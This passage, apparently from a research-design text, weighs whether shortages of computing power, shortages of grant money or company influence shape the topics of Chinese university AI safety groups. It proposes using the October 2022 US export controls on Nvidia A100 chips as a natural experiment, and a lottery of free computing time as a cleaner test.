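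The table shows what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Main cause | Groups without company ties | Groups that gain a company partner |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing | Few large training experiments, but plenty of small-model interpretability and cheap tests for deception | More large training experiments if the partner supplies chips without conditions |
| Too little grant money | Little work on topics that no state programme covers, even cheap ones | A shift toward whatever the company funds, which reverses when a grant for another topic arrives |
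| Company influence | Long-term work continues, including in groups with few chips | A shift toward the company's topics, including in groups that already have enough chips and grants |

A company may have much more influence over a research group that is short of computing power or money. In that case, topics would change after an industry tie mainly in groups that had few chips or grants beforehand. To test this, researchers would need to know each group's resources and topics before its first tie.

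Export controls offer a possible test of whether a shortage of chips leads university groups to form company ties. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 to China in October 2022, shortly before most Chinese groups began to study chatbots. By then, some university groups presumably had many of these chips and others had few. If the groups with few chips later formed more company ties, the shortage probably helped to cause those ties. If they also did fewer large training experiments but just as much interpretability research on small models, a lack of computing power would explain the missing experiments. Records of each group's chips would have to come from university purchasing notices and the equipment reported in papers, and both are incomplete.

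The groups with large stocks of chips may also have been more famous, with better students and more offers from companies. Comparing their topics before and after October 2022 would partly address this, but few of them worked on long-term safety before then. In a cleaner test, a public computing centre would give free computing time by lottery to safety groups that applied, with no conditions on the topic. If the winners took up large oversight experiments and the losers looked for company partners, a shortage of chips would be causing both the lack of such research and some of the industry ties.
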